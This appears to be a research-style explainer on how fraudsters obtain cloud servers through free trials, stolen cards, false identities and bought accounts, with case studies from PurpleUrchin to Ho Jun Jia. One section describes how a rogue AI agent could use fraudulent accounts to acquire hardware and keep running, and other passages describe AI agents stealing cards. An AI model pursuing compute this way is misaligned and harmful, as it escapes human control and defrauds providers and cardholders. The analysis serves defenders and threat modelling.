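# Fraudulent sign-ups and purchased cloud accounts as a supply of disposable servers

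## What does it mean to get servers through fraudulent accounts?

A server is a computer that does work for other computers over a network, such as hosting a website, sending mail or running a program day and night. Most people who need one rent it over the internet, without ever meeting the provider, from a large cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, or from one of the many smaller companies that compete on price. Criminals use the same arrangement to get servers that they never pay for, or that investigators cannot trace to them. They open fraudulent accounts, meaning accounts with false or stolen details or with no intention to pay, or they buy accounts that somebody else has opened. The servers they get this way are usually disposable, meaning that the user expects the provider to shut each one down and plans to replace it.

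### From sign-up to running machine

This kind of rental is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). In *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, Mell and Grance (2011) give the US standards agency's recommended definition: the customer rents processing, storage and networks and can run any software on them, including the operating system, while the provider controls the hardware. They also list "on-demand self-service" as an essential feature of cloud computing, meaning that customers can start machines without dealing with anyone at the provider. This makes fraud possible at scale, because no employee reviews the applicant. The cheapest common product is the virtual private server (VPS), a share of a physical machine that the customer rents as if it were a whole computer, often for a few dollars a month.

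The customer opens an account with a name, an email address and often a phone number, then adds a payment method, usually a card. The provider may test the card. DigitalOcean, an American company that rents out small servers, may ask the bank for a temporary hold when a customer adds a card, which it releases immediately. The hold shows that a bank issued the card and will authorise future charges, but not that the person typing in the number is the cardholder.

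The provider then applies a quota, a limit on how much computing one account may run. AWS counts it in virtual processors, and new accounts may start below the standard limits, according to a passage from its FAQ that a user pasted into the AWS forum thread *Vcpu limit in ec2 instances*. The customer chooses and starts a machine within the quota. The provider measures usage from that point and bills for it later.

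### Why the provider ends up lending

AWS compares its pricing to that of water and electricity because customers pay for what they consume and can stop at any time. It issues an invoice at the end of the month. By default, it then charges the card on file, which AWS says elsewhere it typically does between the first and fifth day of the next month. Someone who starts a server on the second of the month can therefore use it for about four weeks before AWS tries to collect payment. AWS has in effect made a small loan to a stranger, without knowing the customer's physical location as a water company would.

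Providers limit how much unpaid usage an account can build up. Google Cloud's *Find out your Cloud Billing account type and charging cycle* describes a threshold, for example $100, at which the company charges the card without waiting for the end of the month. Customers cannot choose their threshold, and Google raises it for accounts in good standing once their spending has triggered a charge. DigitalOcean's *How to Pay Your Bill* lists thresholds from $25, for a tier that requires no prepayment, to $4,000, for a tier that requires a $4,000 prepayment. If a VPS costs $5 a month, even the $25 threshold covers five of them for a month.

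Accounts can go slightly over these ceilings. Google Cloud warns that its billing systems lag behind usage, so an account that runs up costs very quickly can end up owing more than its threshold. Fraudulent users have a strong incentive to spend this quickly because they don't intend to pay.

A server can keep running after a charge fails. According to DigitalOcean's *Late Payments*, the company first puts the account on hold, which blocks new servers but leaves existing ones running. If the debt remains, the company powers them down, and after that it may delete them. It publishes no fixed timetable for these steps.

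Providers could require payment in advance, as they already do for some products. DigitalOcean requires promotional credit or a positive balance for its AI inference and managed agent services, and suspends them when the money runs out. It bills for all its other products, including ordinary servers, after use. The likely reason is commercial, since stopping a server as soon as the balance reaches zero would also take down an honest customer's website. Prepayment works against people who don't pay, but it does much less against stolen cards, because those payments go through at first and are reversed later.

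### Where the accounts come from

Repeated free trials are the simplest source. On Google Cloud, a welcome credit covers the costs of a trial account, and Google bills nothing unless the customer upgrades to a paid account. A person who can pass as a new customer gets the credit again. Stripe's guide *Free trial abuse* treats this as fraud and distinguishes it from the ordinary case of a customer who tries a product and leaves. The abuser never meant to become a paying customer and keeps changing identity details to get another trial. When the aim is to make money from the computing itself, usually by mining cryptocurrency, the practice is called freejacking. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* describes one such campaign. According to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), the identity-check rule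 that the department proposed that January expressly counts free and trial offerings as infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

People have long used stolen and false cards to get disposable servers from paid hosting services. *How hosting providers can battle fraudulent sign-ups* (2012), by Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malware and publishes blocklists of their sources, describes customers who sought out cheap VPS and cloud hosting with automated sign-up. They knew that the host would close their accounts quickly once it saw what they were doing, so they usually paid with stolen credit cards or other people's PayPal accounts. Some hosts told Spamhaus that half of all their new subscriptions were fraudulent. That figure comes from companies that had sought help, so it is weak evidence about the average host in 2012 and even weaker evidence about hosts today.

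Spamhaus said criminals use stolen cards to hide who they are and to avoid spending their own money. False identities are a separate category because someone may have only the first motive, paying every bill in full and lying only about his name. The provider gets paid, but police who ask who the customer is get the name of someone who doesn't exist or wasn't involved. The false identity may be that of a real person whose details leaked, or it may be synthetic, meaning it combines real and made-up details.

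Finally, a person can skip the sign-up and buy an account. Sellers offer verified accounts, which have already passed checks such as a phone code, a card check or an identity document, and aged accounts, which have been left for months or years so that they look established. The billing rules above partly explain why a buyer who plans not to pay would want an account with a history of payment. Google Cloud raises the payment threshold of accounts that have paid before, and DigitalOcean can raise an account's tier and limits as it builds a history of paid invoices.

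In practice these sources overlap. A trial often requires a card, and a bought account may depend on both a synthetic identity and a stolen card. Stripe also observes that people who abuse a company's trials may return later with stolen cards, having learned from the trials how its sign-up works.

### Accounts and machines that belong to someone else

Criminals also get computing by taking over other people's accounts and computers. With a hijacked account, the thief uses a real customer's password or access key to start machines, and the customer gets the bill. With a hacked machine, the criminal controls a computer while its owner still pays for the hardware and electricity. Both can supply servers, and an outside observer who sees only a server sending spam often can't tell which kind it is.

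Unlike a fraudulent account, a hijacked account or hacked machine has a legitimate owner who may notice the misuse. The owner of a hijacked account may see strange machines in the control panel or a bill ten times the usual size, and can then change the password and call the provider. The owner of a hacked machine may notice that it has become slow. Only the fraudster logs in to a fraudulent account, so discovery depends on the provider's own monitoring, complaints from people the server attacks or spams, or a problem with the payment.

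The owner of a stolen card sees only a charge on a bank statement and knows nothing about the server it paid for. When the provider bills after use, the first charge may not appear until weeks after the server started.

The distinction between fraudulent sign-ups and hijacked accounts is less clear when accounts are bought ready-made, because a seller may present a hijacked account as his own. If so, the rightful owner can reclaim the buyer's server at any time.

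### Who loses the money

With a free trial, the provider bears the whole cost, and there is no payment to reverse. The same is true if a card turns out to be false or empty when the bill falls due, which leaves the provider with an unpaid invoice in the name of someone who doesn't exist. If the identity is false but the payment is genuine, the provider loses nothing on the rental, and the harm falls on whoever the server is used against. If the account was bought, the seller has been paid, and whether the provider loses money depends on the card or credit behind the account.

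Stolen cards are more complicated because of the chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after the cardholder disputes it. Visa describes the process in its June 2024 guidelines for merchants. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, which sends the disputed payment back to the merchant's bank. If the dispute is valid, the merchant's bank deducts the sum from the merchant's account. The merchant, here the cloud provider, can contest the dispute with evidence. If it cannot, it bears the loss, and if its account is empty, its bank must cover the sum. The loss is worse for a cloud provider than for a shop, which might at least recover the goods, because used computing time can't be recovered.

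When a cardholder disputes a payment, the card network immediately takes the money back from the provider and adds a fee, according to Stripe's *Disputes and fraud*. The network holds the money until the dispute ends, according to Stripe's *How disputes work*. The exception to the provider's liability is Visa Secure, a system that checks at the time of purchase that the buyer is the cardholder. If the provider uses it and the check succeeds, Visa protects the provider from fraud disputes, and the loss generally stays with the bank that issued the card.

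American debit card figures give some idea of who bears the losses, though they cover all merchants, not just cloud providers. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fed Report Shows Visa, Mastercard Shift More Debit Card Fraud Onto Merchants* cites Federal Reserve figures showing that merchants bore 49.9% of debit card fraud losses in 2023, up from 46.9% in 2021, while banks bore 28.3%, leaving roughly a fifth for cardholders. Fumiko Hayashi's February 2026 briefing for the Kansas City Fed found that fraud rates for purchases without the card present, which include everything bought online, rose between 2021 and 2023 on both kinds of debit network, and that merchants bore most of the increase on each.

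Chargebacks also come far too late to stop a disposable server. According to the payments company Adyen, cardholders generally have up to 120 days from the transaction to dispute it, and up to 540 in some Visa and Mastercard cases. Suppose a fraudster starts a server at AWS on 2 March with a stolen card, and AWS charges the card on 3 April. The cardholder can dispute the charge until 1 August, five months after the server started. Many cardholders will notice much sooner, but even a complaint in April comes after a month of use. The provider does learn from chargebacks which cards to refuse next time.

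### What the servers do

Mining turns computing into money, and is worth doing on someone else's bill even when it would lose money on one's own. Other users want an internet address that isn't linked to them, so that they can host scam sites, send spam or break into other people's systems. Intruders also need command-and-control servers, which send instructions to infected machines and collect the data stolen from them. Spamhaus (2026) counted 14,952 of these servers between January and June 2026, 30% fewer than in the previous six months. DigitalOcean's network had the most newly observed ones, 1,017, while Amazon's had 335 and Microsoft's 172. Spamhaus takes high numbers as a sign that a network or its resellers check customers poorly. But the counts can't show how many of the servers came from fraudulent accounts, and large networks will have more of them simply because of their size.

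### An AI agent as the customer

All of this assumes a human criminal, but a rogue AI agent would also need computers to run on. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools and acts over many steps with little supervision, and it is rogue if no person or organisation controls it. Such an agent has no legal identity, so it has no passport or bank account in its own name. It would need false, borrowed or purchased details even if it could pay every invoice on time, whereas a human fraudster uses a false identity to hide a real one. Researchers who study how a rogue agent might keep itself running, including the AI evaluation organisation METR in its analysis of rogue replication, therefore consider fraudulent accounts as one route to hardware, alongside hacking into machines and finding people willing to rent them on the agent's behalf.

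How useful fraudulent accounts would be depends partly on what they can run. A VPS for a few dollars a month can run the program that directs an agent and calls a model hosted elsewhere. Running a large model takes machines with many specialised processors. These cost far more per hour, and a new account's quota may well exclude them.

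## How do free trials and stolen cards become running servers?

The best documented case is PurpleUrchin, a freejacking campaign in which a group opened more than 130,000 accounts at cloud companies and used them to mine cryptocurrency. Sysdig, a cloud security company, discovered and named the campaign in October 2022. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a longer analysis in January 2023. Unit 42 calls the group Automated Libra and says it is based in South Africa.

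Many of the group's targets were build services. When a programmer changes a program, a build service starts a fresh machine, tests and packages the new version on it, and then discards the machine. GitHub, the website where many programmers keep their code, offers one with a free monthly allowance. A build service's machines run whatever code the customer supplies, including mining programs. The group also used Heroku, which runs web applications for its customers, and Togglebox, which rents out VPSs.

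### What the investigators found

Sysdig's investigation began with a suspicious file on Docker Hub, a public library of containers (programs packaged to run the same way on any machine). *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) reports that this lead took the company to more than 30 GitHub accounts, 2,000 Heroku accounts and 900 accounts at a build service called Buddy. The group behind the accounts created and used each of its GitHub projects within a day or two. Some projects disappeared while Sysdig was watching, and Morin could not tell whether GitHub had removed them or the group had deleted them after using up the free allowance.

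Unit 42 had much more data than Sysdig, over 250 GB from the group's containers and access logs. It counted more than 130,000 accounts, 100,723 of them on Heroku, and traced the group's activity back to August 2019. Sysdig had found only about 3,000 accounts, probably mostly because it could see less of the campaign, but the campaign was also still growing. GitHub sign-ups rose steeply in November 2022, even though Sysdig had published its findings, including a list of the group's GitHub usernames, on 25 October. At the peak, the group opened three to five accounts a minute.

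The group probably didn't keep up that pace for long. At three to five accounts a minute, it would have created between 4,300 and 7,200 a day, so the accounts that Unit 42 counted outside Heroku, about 30,000, would have taken only four to seven days. Unit 42 warns that its GitHub count is incomplete, so the group may have kept up the pace for longer. Still, something other than the speed of sign-up seems to have limited the campaign.

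The group's software filled in the sign-up forms and used simple image analysis to solve the picture puzzle GitHub showed to keep programs out. Unit 42 didn't measure how often this worked, but inferred from the number of accounts that the method, along with the group's other tactics, was very effective. In TechTarget's *Cryptomining campaign abused free GitHub account trials*, Morin said automation was the main reason for the campaign's success because it let the group keep creating accounts.

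The group also built its operation to survive losses. It put each part in its own container, so the rest could keep running if one part failed or a provider shut it down. The free accounts did most of the work, but the group appears to have reserved a few whole servers for the parts that had to stay up, such as the web servers that tracked the miners.

Sysdig could find all this because the group kept its tools in a public library. A more careful group would have left far fewer traces, so PurpleUrchin is better evidence of what one automated operation can do than of how common such operations are. Morin told TechTarget that Sysdig didn't know whether anyone else was doing the same.

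### Play and run

Some of the platforms let an account continue past its free allowance and run up a bill. On those platforms, the group used the computing until it reached the time or money limit, then stopped and left the bill unpaid, which Unit 42 calls "play and run". Computer Weekly's *Cyber gang abused free trials to exploit public cloud CPU resources* compares this to leaving a restaurant without paying.

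One of the largest unpaid balances that Unit 42 found was $190. It suspects that other accounts owed much more, given the size of the operation, but gives no example. A balance of about $190 is to be expected given the billing thresholds described earlier, since a provider that charges the card at $100 won't usually lose thousands of dollars on one new account.

Unit 42 inferred from unpaid balances, with high confidence, that the group had opened "some of the accounts" with stolen or fake cards. Computer Weekly makes this claim about all 130,000 accounts, which is more than the evidence supports.

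### What one account is worth

Sysdig's cost estimate starts from GitHub's free allowance, then 2,000 minutes a month, or about 33 hours on a machine with two processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Morin valued this at $15 per account per month, which is what a paying customer would owe for the cheapest comparable machine. She put free accounts at the other services at $7 to $10. At these prices, she estimated, the group would need several thousand free accounts and use about $103,000 of GitHub's resources to earn $137.

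Dividing $103,000 by $15 gives about 6,900 accounts, each used for one month. The miner therefore earns about two cents per account, and GitHub gives away about $750 of computing for every dollar the miner makes.

Morin used list prices, and GitHub's own cost of running the machines is surely lower, so the true loss is smaller than $103,000. The $137 seems to be the value of one Monero, a cryptocurrency popular with criminals because its payments are hard to trace. But PurpleUrchin was mining more obscure coins, such as Tidecoin, which Morin thought barely profitable even at scale.

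Another ratio often cited in this context, $53 of loss for every dollar of profit, comes from Sysdig's study of TeamTNT, a group that mined on machines it had broken into. *Google's Vertex AI Platform Gets Freejacked* (Clark, 2023) wrongly attributes it to PurpleUrchin. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) describes how Sysdig tested many types of AWS machine and found that mining one Monero cost a median of about $11,000 in rental fees. Sysdig traced about 40 Monero, then worth $8,100, to TeamTNT, and so estimated the victims' bills at around $430,000.

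PurpleUrchin's ratio is worse for two reasons. Mining one Monero coin took computing worth about nine times as much at list prices, probably because build minutes sell for more than ordinary server time. Monero's price had also fallen from about $200 to $137 between the two estimates.

If all the 130,000 accounts had been on GitHub and each had lasted a full month, they would have earned about two cents each, or $2,600 in total, and consumed nearly $2 million of computing at list prices. The usual explanation for why anyone would bother is that the work goes into writing the software, and that once it runs, opening another account takes almost no effort. Clark adds that small sums go further where the cost of living is low. Even so, $2,600 is not much for a campaign that ran for years. Morin suggested that the group might instead be practising before moving on to more valuable coins, trying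 to gain control of a small cryptocurrency by doing most of its mining, or creating a distraction from something else.

A free account is worth far more to someone who needs a computer than to someone mining cryptocurrency. A miner earns two cents from $15 of computing, while someone who wants to send spam or direct an attack gets a machine that would otherwise have cost close to the list price. Free build minutes suit that person badly because the machine disappears when each job ends, but a free web application or a trial VPS would do. The low income from mining is therefore a poor guide to how much effort other criminals would put into getting the same accounts.

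### Free courses and Google's Vertex AI

In 2023 Sysdig found a campaign that made more from each account. Clark describes an attacker, probably in Indonesia, who used software to open fake accounts through free Coursera courses. These courses gave students free access to Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running machine-learning models. He started dozens of machines per account and mined a cryptocurrency called Dero until the trial resources ran out.

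Clark guesses that each machine earned a dollar or two over its lifetime. An account with dozens of machines would then have earned tens of dollars, roughly a thousand times what Morin's figures imply for a free GitHub account. The attacker got this computing through a partner's course, not through a trial Google offered to the general public, so an anti-abuse rule that covered only Google's own sign-up page might have missed it.

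Clark says AI platforms are appealing because their graphics processors mine about six times as fast as a similar ordinary processor. It isn't clear that this attacker got any graphics processors. The commands Sysdig published request machines with six ordinary processors, 12 GB of memory and software that can use a graphics processor, but they don't request the graphics processor itself. The case is good evidence that attackers can use fake accounts to get many modest machines, but only weak evidence that they can get the expensive hardware large AI models need.

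### The supply of stolen cards

Free trials run out, and many providers ask for a card before granting a trial. Fraudsters use stolen cards, which are plentiful, to get around both limits.

Thieves often get card numbers by planting malicious code on the payment pages of online shops, which copies the details as customers type them. The *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* from Recorded Future, a company that monitors criminal markets, counts more than 10,500 such infections active in 2025 and estimates that they exposed over 23 million transactions. Criminals offered 142 million card records for sale on the markets the company watches, 19% fewer than in 2024, partly because police had closed a large marketplace. They gave away another 142 million, an increase of 26%, but many of these lacked the name and address that a fraudster usually needs to buy things online.

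AI agents have begun to do some of the stealing. According to SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026), an attacker used them to break into three payment processors and take 737,793 cards. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company, learned of this from a server that the attacker had left open to the internet. ThreatRoundup's summary of the case, *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), reports that 400,250 of the cards hadn't expired, 184,965 came with their security codes, and SOCRadar had not seen any of them on sale. Two months earlier, Constantin's *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (2026) reported a similar case that the security company Gambit had uncovered.

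These are large thefts, but the 737,793 cards amount to about half a percent of the cards criminals offered for sale in 2025, and cards were not scarce before AI agents started stealing them.

Stolen cards are also cheap. Researchers at the security company CloudSEK found one shop's records on an exposed server, according to IntelFusions' *Brazilian Telegram shop sold 35,000 stolen payment cards* (2026). The shop had 35,285 cards in stock at 6 to 20 reais (roughly $1 to $4) each. It also sold phone numbers for verifying new accounts and a service for checking whether a card still worked, so customers could get most of what a sign-up form requires from one shop.

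At these prices a stolen card isn't worth buying to mine on free build minutes, because it costs at least fifty times what the account will earn. A miner would roughly break even on an account that can run up $190 in charges. At Lang's ratio of 53 to 1, that much server time would have mined about $3.60 of Monero in 2022, roughly the price of a card. The miner could still profit by using one card at several providers. A card is clearly worth buying for a spammer, who gets $190 worth of servers for a few dollars.

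### Testing a card without alerting its owner

The bank may already have cancelled a stolen card, or the card may have expired, so criminals test cards before they sell or use them. They submit a tiny payment, or only a request to save the card for later, through a merchant's payment page. If the bank approves it, the card works.

The cardholder is unlikely to notice a stolen card being tested. According to Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*, fraudsters prefer to test a card with a request to save it because the request doesn't usually appear on the cardholder's statement, and people tend to overlook very small payments.

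Card testing is a business of its own. Mastercard describes a service called Try2Check that ran tens of millions of checks a year and earned its operator at least $18 million in bitcoin before the authorities took it down. At the peak of a wave of testing in 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. Recorded Future found that testing services on the messaging app Telegram handled at least 27 million card records in 2025. That number includes more than stolen cards, because some of the services also generate card numbers and test them. Criminals ran tests through more than 1,350 merchant accounts that year, 94% of which Recorded Future had never seen before. They keep changing accounts because banks learn to distrust the old ones.

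Recorded Future's *The $0 Transaction That Signaled a Nation-State Cyberattack* follows one stolen card. Someone tested it on 28 September 2025, probably soon after the theft, and again on 10 October. Two more tests on 21 October suggest that the card had been sold and that the buyer was checking that it worked. The next day someone tried to use it to spend about $200 at the AI company Anthropic, which blocked the payment. The following month, Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign on its platform. Recorded Future suspects a connection but can't prove one. The attempted purchase was for an AI service, but buying a server with a stolen card would work the same way.

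When a cloud provider checks a card at sign-up, it sends the bank much the same request as a criminal who tested the card the day before. A stolen card that has just passed the criminal's test will probably pass the provider's check too, and the cardholder sees no sign of that check.

When the provider bills after use, the fraud may go unnoticed for weeks, and on a free trial it may never be noticed. If the provider takes a card only as proof of good faith and never charges it, the cardholder has nothing to dispute, so the provider won't learn from a chargeback that the card was stolen.

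The bank can catch the fraud earlier than the cloud provider can. Recorded Future says that a payment at a merchant known for card testing is a strong sign that a card is stolen, and advises banks to replace such cards or watch them more closely. In its example, the attempted purchase came 24 days after the first test, which gave a bank that knew about the merchant ample time to act. The cloud provider doesn't see what happened to the card elsewhere unless its payment company or the bank passes on a warning.

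### How providers responded

Build services were already fighting miners more than a year before Sysdig discovered PurpleUrchin. In May 2021 GitLab (2021), a competitor of GitHub, began to require a credit or debit card from new users who wanted free build minutes on its machines. It verified the card with a one-dollar authorisation but did not charge it. GitLab said the miners were driving up its costs, slowing the service for other users and keeping its staff at work around the clock. It acknowledged that "we will never fully solve platform abuse", but argued that each new barrier makes abuse harder and more expensive.

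Morin's figures help explain why that could work. If a free account earns a miner two cents, requiring a working card can wipe out the profit even when cards cost only a dollar and the check catches no one. The argument is weaker for a fraudster who uses cards from the free lists or wants the machine for something other than mining.

GitLab also had to make sure that blocked users' jobs stopped and that their scheduled jobs no longer ran, and it closed gaps that had let jobs run from deleted accounts. Until then, closing a miner's account didn't always stop the mining. The card rule at first exempted everyone who had joined before 17 May 2021, but GitLab said it would extend the rule if the abuse moved to existing free accounts.

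Docker (2021), the company behind Docker Hub, went further the next month and removed automatic builds from its free plan. In April, build hours had reached twice the usual load, and by the end of the month the company had deactivated about 10,000 accounts for mining. Another 2,200 or so miners appeared the following week. Like GitLab, Docker complained of higher costs and of slower builds for paying customers, as well as "many sleepless nights" for its staff.

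The effect of these measures is hard to isolate. Wayne Haber, GitLab's director of engineering, told The Daily Swig that the abuse rises and falls with both providers' countermeasures and the value of the coins. A drop in abuse after a new rule might therefore come from the rule or from a fall in coin prices.

Heroku took the most drastic step, announcing on 25 August 2022 that it would end its free plans. It said that its product, engineering and security teams were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse of these plans, and that it wanted them to work on what paying customers needed. It may also have had commercial motives, since the same announcement set out a strategy centred on business customers. Heroku pointed users to its paid plans, which then started at $7 a month for running an application. It didn't mention PurpleUrchin, which nobody had yet described in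 public, but Unit 42's count of 100,723 accounts five months later makes its complaint easy to believe.

This also hurt honest users, including students and hobbyists who had used the free plans for years. Heroku promised a separate programme for students and non-profit organisations. Sysdig's Michael Clark told TechTarget that companies such as GitHub are in a difficult position. They want sign-up to be easy and rely heavily on free trials to attract users, but he said that anything easy enough for a new customer is also easy enough for an attacker.

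Heroku closed its free plans on 28 November 2022 (Heroku, 2022), the same month that Unit 42 saw PurpleUrchin's GitHub sign-ups rise sharply. Unit 42 doesn't connect the two events, and the timing may be a coincidence. But PurpleUrchin already had working software for GitHub and three months' notice that the free plans would end.

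## What does a false identity add to a false payment card?

A working stolen card will get a fraudster through sign-up, but the new account still has a small quota and a low billing threshold. To get more, he has to convince the provider that he is a customer who needs a lot of computing and will pay for it. Providers raise quotas, postpone bills and offer special credits for customers they trust, so a single convincing account can be worth thousands of ordinary ones.

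A fraudster can be convincing by taking over a real person's identity, assembling a synthetic one, setting up or inventing a company, or posing as a student.

### A stolen identity: Ho Jun Jia

In 2016 a Singaporean named Ho Jun Jia opened an AWS account in his own name to mine cryptocurrency. AWS barred him after a few months because he couldn't pay, according to The New Paper's *Singaporean impersonated US game developer chairman to buy $7m of cloud services* (2022). The next year he forged American driving licences for members of an online fraud forum, and the forum's owner rewarded him with the names, addresses and card details of about 70 people. One of them was Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video game company Riot Games. Ho got into Merrill's American Express account and diverted its emails to an address that resembled Merrill's own.

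On 3 November 2017 Ho opened a new AWS account as Merrill, and in three months he used about $5.2 million of computing. AWS suspended the account for verification several times. Each time Ho got the documents it wanted from Merrill's American Express account, and he also forged a driving licence with a photograph of Merrill that he had found online. He used about $1.87 million in December and $3.21 million in January, leaving about $120,000 for November. The charges for December failed, but Ho persuaded AWS to continue the service. AWS finally suspended the account on 27 January, after several failed attempts to reach him by email about the earlier bills. Ho therefore used about three-fifths of the computing in January, probably most of that after AWS knew that a very large payment had failed.

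Merrill's name worked so well partly because he was already a large AWS customer. Threatpost's 2019 report on the American indictment describes how Ho also registered a web domain that imitated a company Merrill's organisation had recently bought, and invented a man called Daniel Piers to correspond with AWS. According to the US Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*, Ho's deceptions won him extra account privileges, more processing power and storage, and deferred billing, which let him keep running machines and pay later than usual. He was briefly one of AWS's largest users of data by volume. AWS would have had good reason to cut off a stranger for using that much, but a games company might really need it.

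The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022) reports that Ho tried the same scheme on AWS with another man's details and got $21 of computing. Ho may have put much less effort into the second account, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. Still, he approached AWS under three names, and only the famous one got him millions of dollars' worth of computing.

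Ho also posed as Merrill to get about $250,000 of computing from Google Cloud. Google suspended that account on 23 February 2018 after telling him that it couldn't collect payment, according to HostAdvice's *Singaporean Deceived AWS and Google For Cloud Computing Services*. Both providers later refunded American Express after receiving chargebacks. Merrill's financial staff had paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud, perhaps because charges from AWS were normal for them. A victim who already uses a provider may be slower to notice a fraudulent account there.

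The Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024) describes how officers traced a user ID to Ho's social media accounts and arrested him in September 2019, about 20 months after AWS closed the account. A Singapore court sentenced him to ten years in June 2022.

A group would need about 27,000 accounts to run up $5.2 million in unpaid charges if each account owed $190, one of the largest unpaid balances that Unit 42 found in the PurpleUrchin campaign.

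### A false company: Charles Parks

Ho needed a particular victim, but Charles O. Parks III, a Nebraskan who presented himself online as a business expert, used his own companies. Between January and August 2021 he took more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers without paying and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. The US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* describes how he registered accounts under various names, some with email addresses from two companies he operated, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He told one provider that he was building a global online training company and wanted "to serve 10,000 students simultaneously". Neither the training company nor the students existed, but the story gave the provider an innocent explanation for why a new customer wanted so many machines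 at once.

Prosecutors didn't name the providers, but the indictment's descriptions, quoted in DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme*, fit Amazon, in Seattle, and Microsoft, in Redmond. The Seattle company lost $2.5 million and the Redmond company more than $969,000.

Parks opened five accounts at one of the two providers, according to Reddick in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. Each account used about $500,000 of computing on average if that was the Seattle company, or about $190,000 if it was the Redmond company. Twice he was using a new account within a day of losing the previous one for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". The provider had recognised the fraud both times, but accepted him again because he came back with another name and email address.

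The providers asked Parks about his usage and his growing unpaid balances, and he put them off. As with Ho, the payment problems came before anyone established who the customer was. Parks later boasted in a video that he had spent ten days writing a "really nice crypto script" and hadn't worked for the rest of the year. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes.

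Checking Parks's passport wouldn't have exposed his main lie, because he was a real person who operated the companies he named but invented their business. An identity check might have linked his later accounts to the first one, which would have been very useful, but it couldn't have shown whether 10,000 students were waiting.

Both men also mined far more per dollar of computing than the miners on free accounts did. Parks used about $3.60 of computing for each dollar he mined, compared with roughly $750 for PurpleUrchin on Morin's figures. Cryptocurrency prices explain part of the gap. The hardware probably explains some of it too, because both men mined Ether, which miners in those years produced mostly with graphics processors. The Justice Department's announcements don't specify the machines, but if Ho and Parks did get graphics processors in bulk, a convincing story can persuade providers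 to relax the quotas that keep costly AI hardware away from new accounts. This evidence is from 2017 to 2021, and the providers may have become harder to persuade since.

Some false companies apply to become the provider's business partners. Microsoft sells much of its cloud through resellers, and Microsoft's *Anti-fraud best practices* notes that these partners have privileged access to their customers' systems, handle billing and set up services. A fraudster who became a partner would therefore gain much more than one who signed up as a customer. Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reports that the company rejected 49,000 fraudulent partnership enrolments in the year to April 2025. That figure does not show how many false partners were accepted.

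### False and borrowed student status: Peach Sandstorm

Cloud companies offer special terms to students, who have little money now but may later choose their employer's cloud provider. In 2024 Microsoft reported that Peach Sandstorm, a hacking group it believes works for Iran's Revolutionary Guard, had been using student offers to get servers. The group opened Azure accounts with ordinary Outlook email addresses and created Azure for Students subscriptions in them. Microsoft doesn't explain how the group passed as students.

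The group also used the identities of real people. It tried common passwords on accounts at thousands of organisations, and when it got into one at a school or university, it used an existing Azure subscription or created a new one. A new subscription was a purchase made in the name of the account's real owner, who knew nothing about it. Between April and July 2024 the group attacked organisations in several sectors, but Microsoft saw it obtain servers only through the education accounts.

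Microsoft lists 16 web addresses on Azure that the group used to control Tickler, a program it had planted on victims' computers so that it could get back in. The targets included satellite companies, oil and gas firms and government bodies in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. A command server needs hardly any processing power, and an Iranian state group could presumably afford a few, but it couldn't sign up with an American company under its own name. The addresses also ended in one of Microsoft's domains, which probably made the traffic look more ordinary to anyone watching a victim's network.

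Judging by its own account, Microsoft found this operation while investigating the malware and the group behind it, not through an unpaid bill. It then shut down the accounts and told the affected organisations. It had seen several other Iranian groups use similar methods in the preceding months. A provider that relied on failed payments to find false customers would have missed all of these groups.

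### Synthetic identities

A stolen identity belongs to a real person who may eventually object. A fraudster can avoid this with a synthetic identity, which mixes details so that no real person matches all of them. He might attach a real person's identity number to an invented name, then add an address and phone number that he controls, so any bill from the provider goes to him. Each detail can pass a check on its own because the identity number is valid, the address exists and somebody answers the phone.

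The details don't belong together, though. A provider that can compare them with an official record will find that the number belongs to somebody else, but checking only whether each detail looks valid won't reveal this. If the fraudster pays with a stolen card, the cardholder can also still complain.

A synthetic person also has no reputation. Ho got his large quotas because Merrill was rich, well known and already a customer, whereas an invented person has to build up a history of payments. Synthetic identities are therefore better suited to opening many small accounts than one large one, unless the fraudster is willing to wait or buys an account with a history that someone else has built up.

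The closest thing to a synthetic identity in these cases is Daniel Piers, whom Ho invented and then linked to a real company through an imitation web domain. Ho seems to have used Piers only as a name for writing to AWS, so Piers is not a full synthetic identity, but he shows how an invented person can use a real organisation's reputation.

### The trade in forged documents

Ho could answer AWS's demands for documents because he was good at forging them, but fraudsters no longer need that skill. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) describes how Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, used to spend up to a week editing a single high-quality fake by hand. He then made templates to speed up the work, and later built a website called OnlyFake that filled in the customer's chosen details automatically. He added generative AI when it became widely available. The site could produce an image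 of a driving licence lying on a carpet or desk, as if its owner had just photographed it with a phone. It charged $15 per document, and its users included North Koreans posing as remote IT workers.

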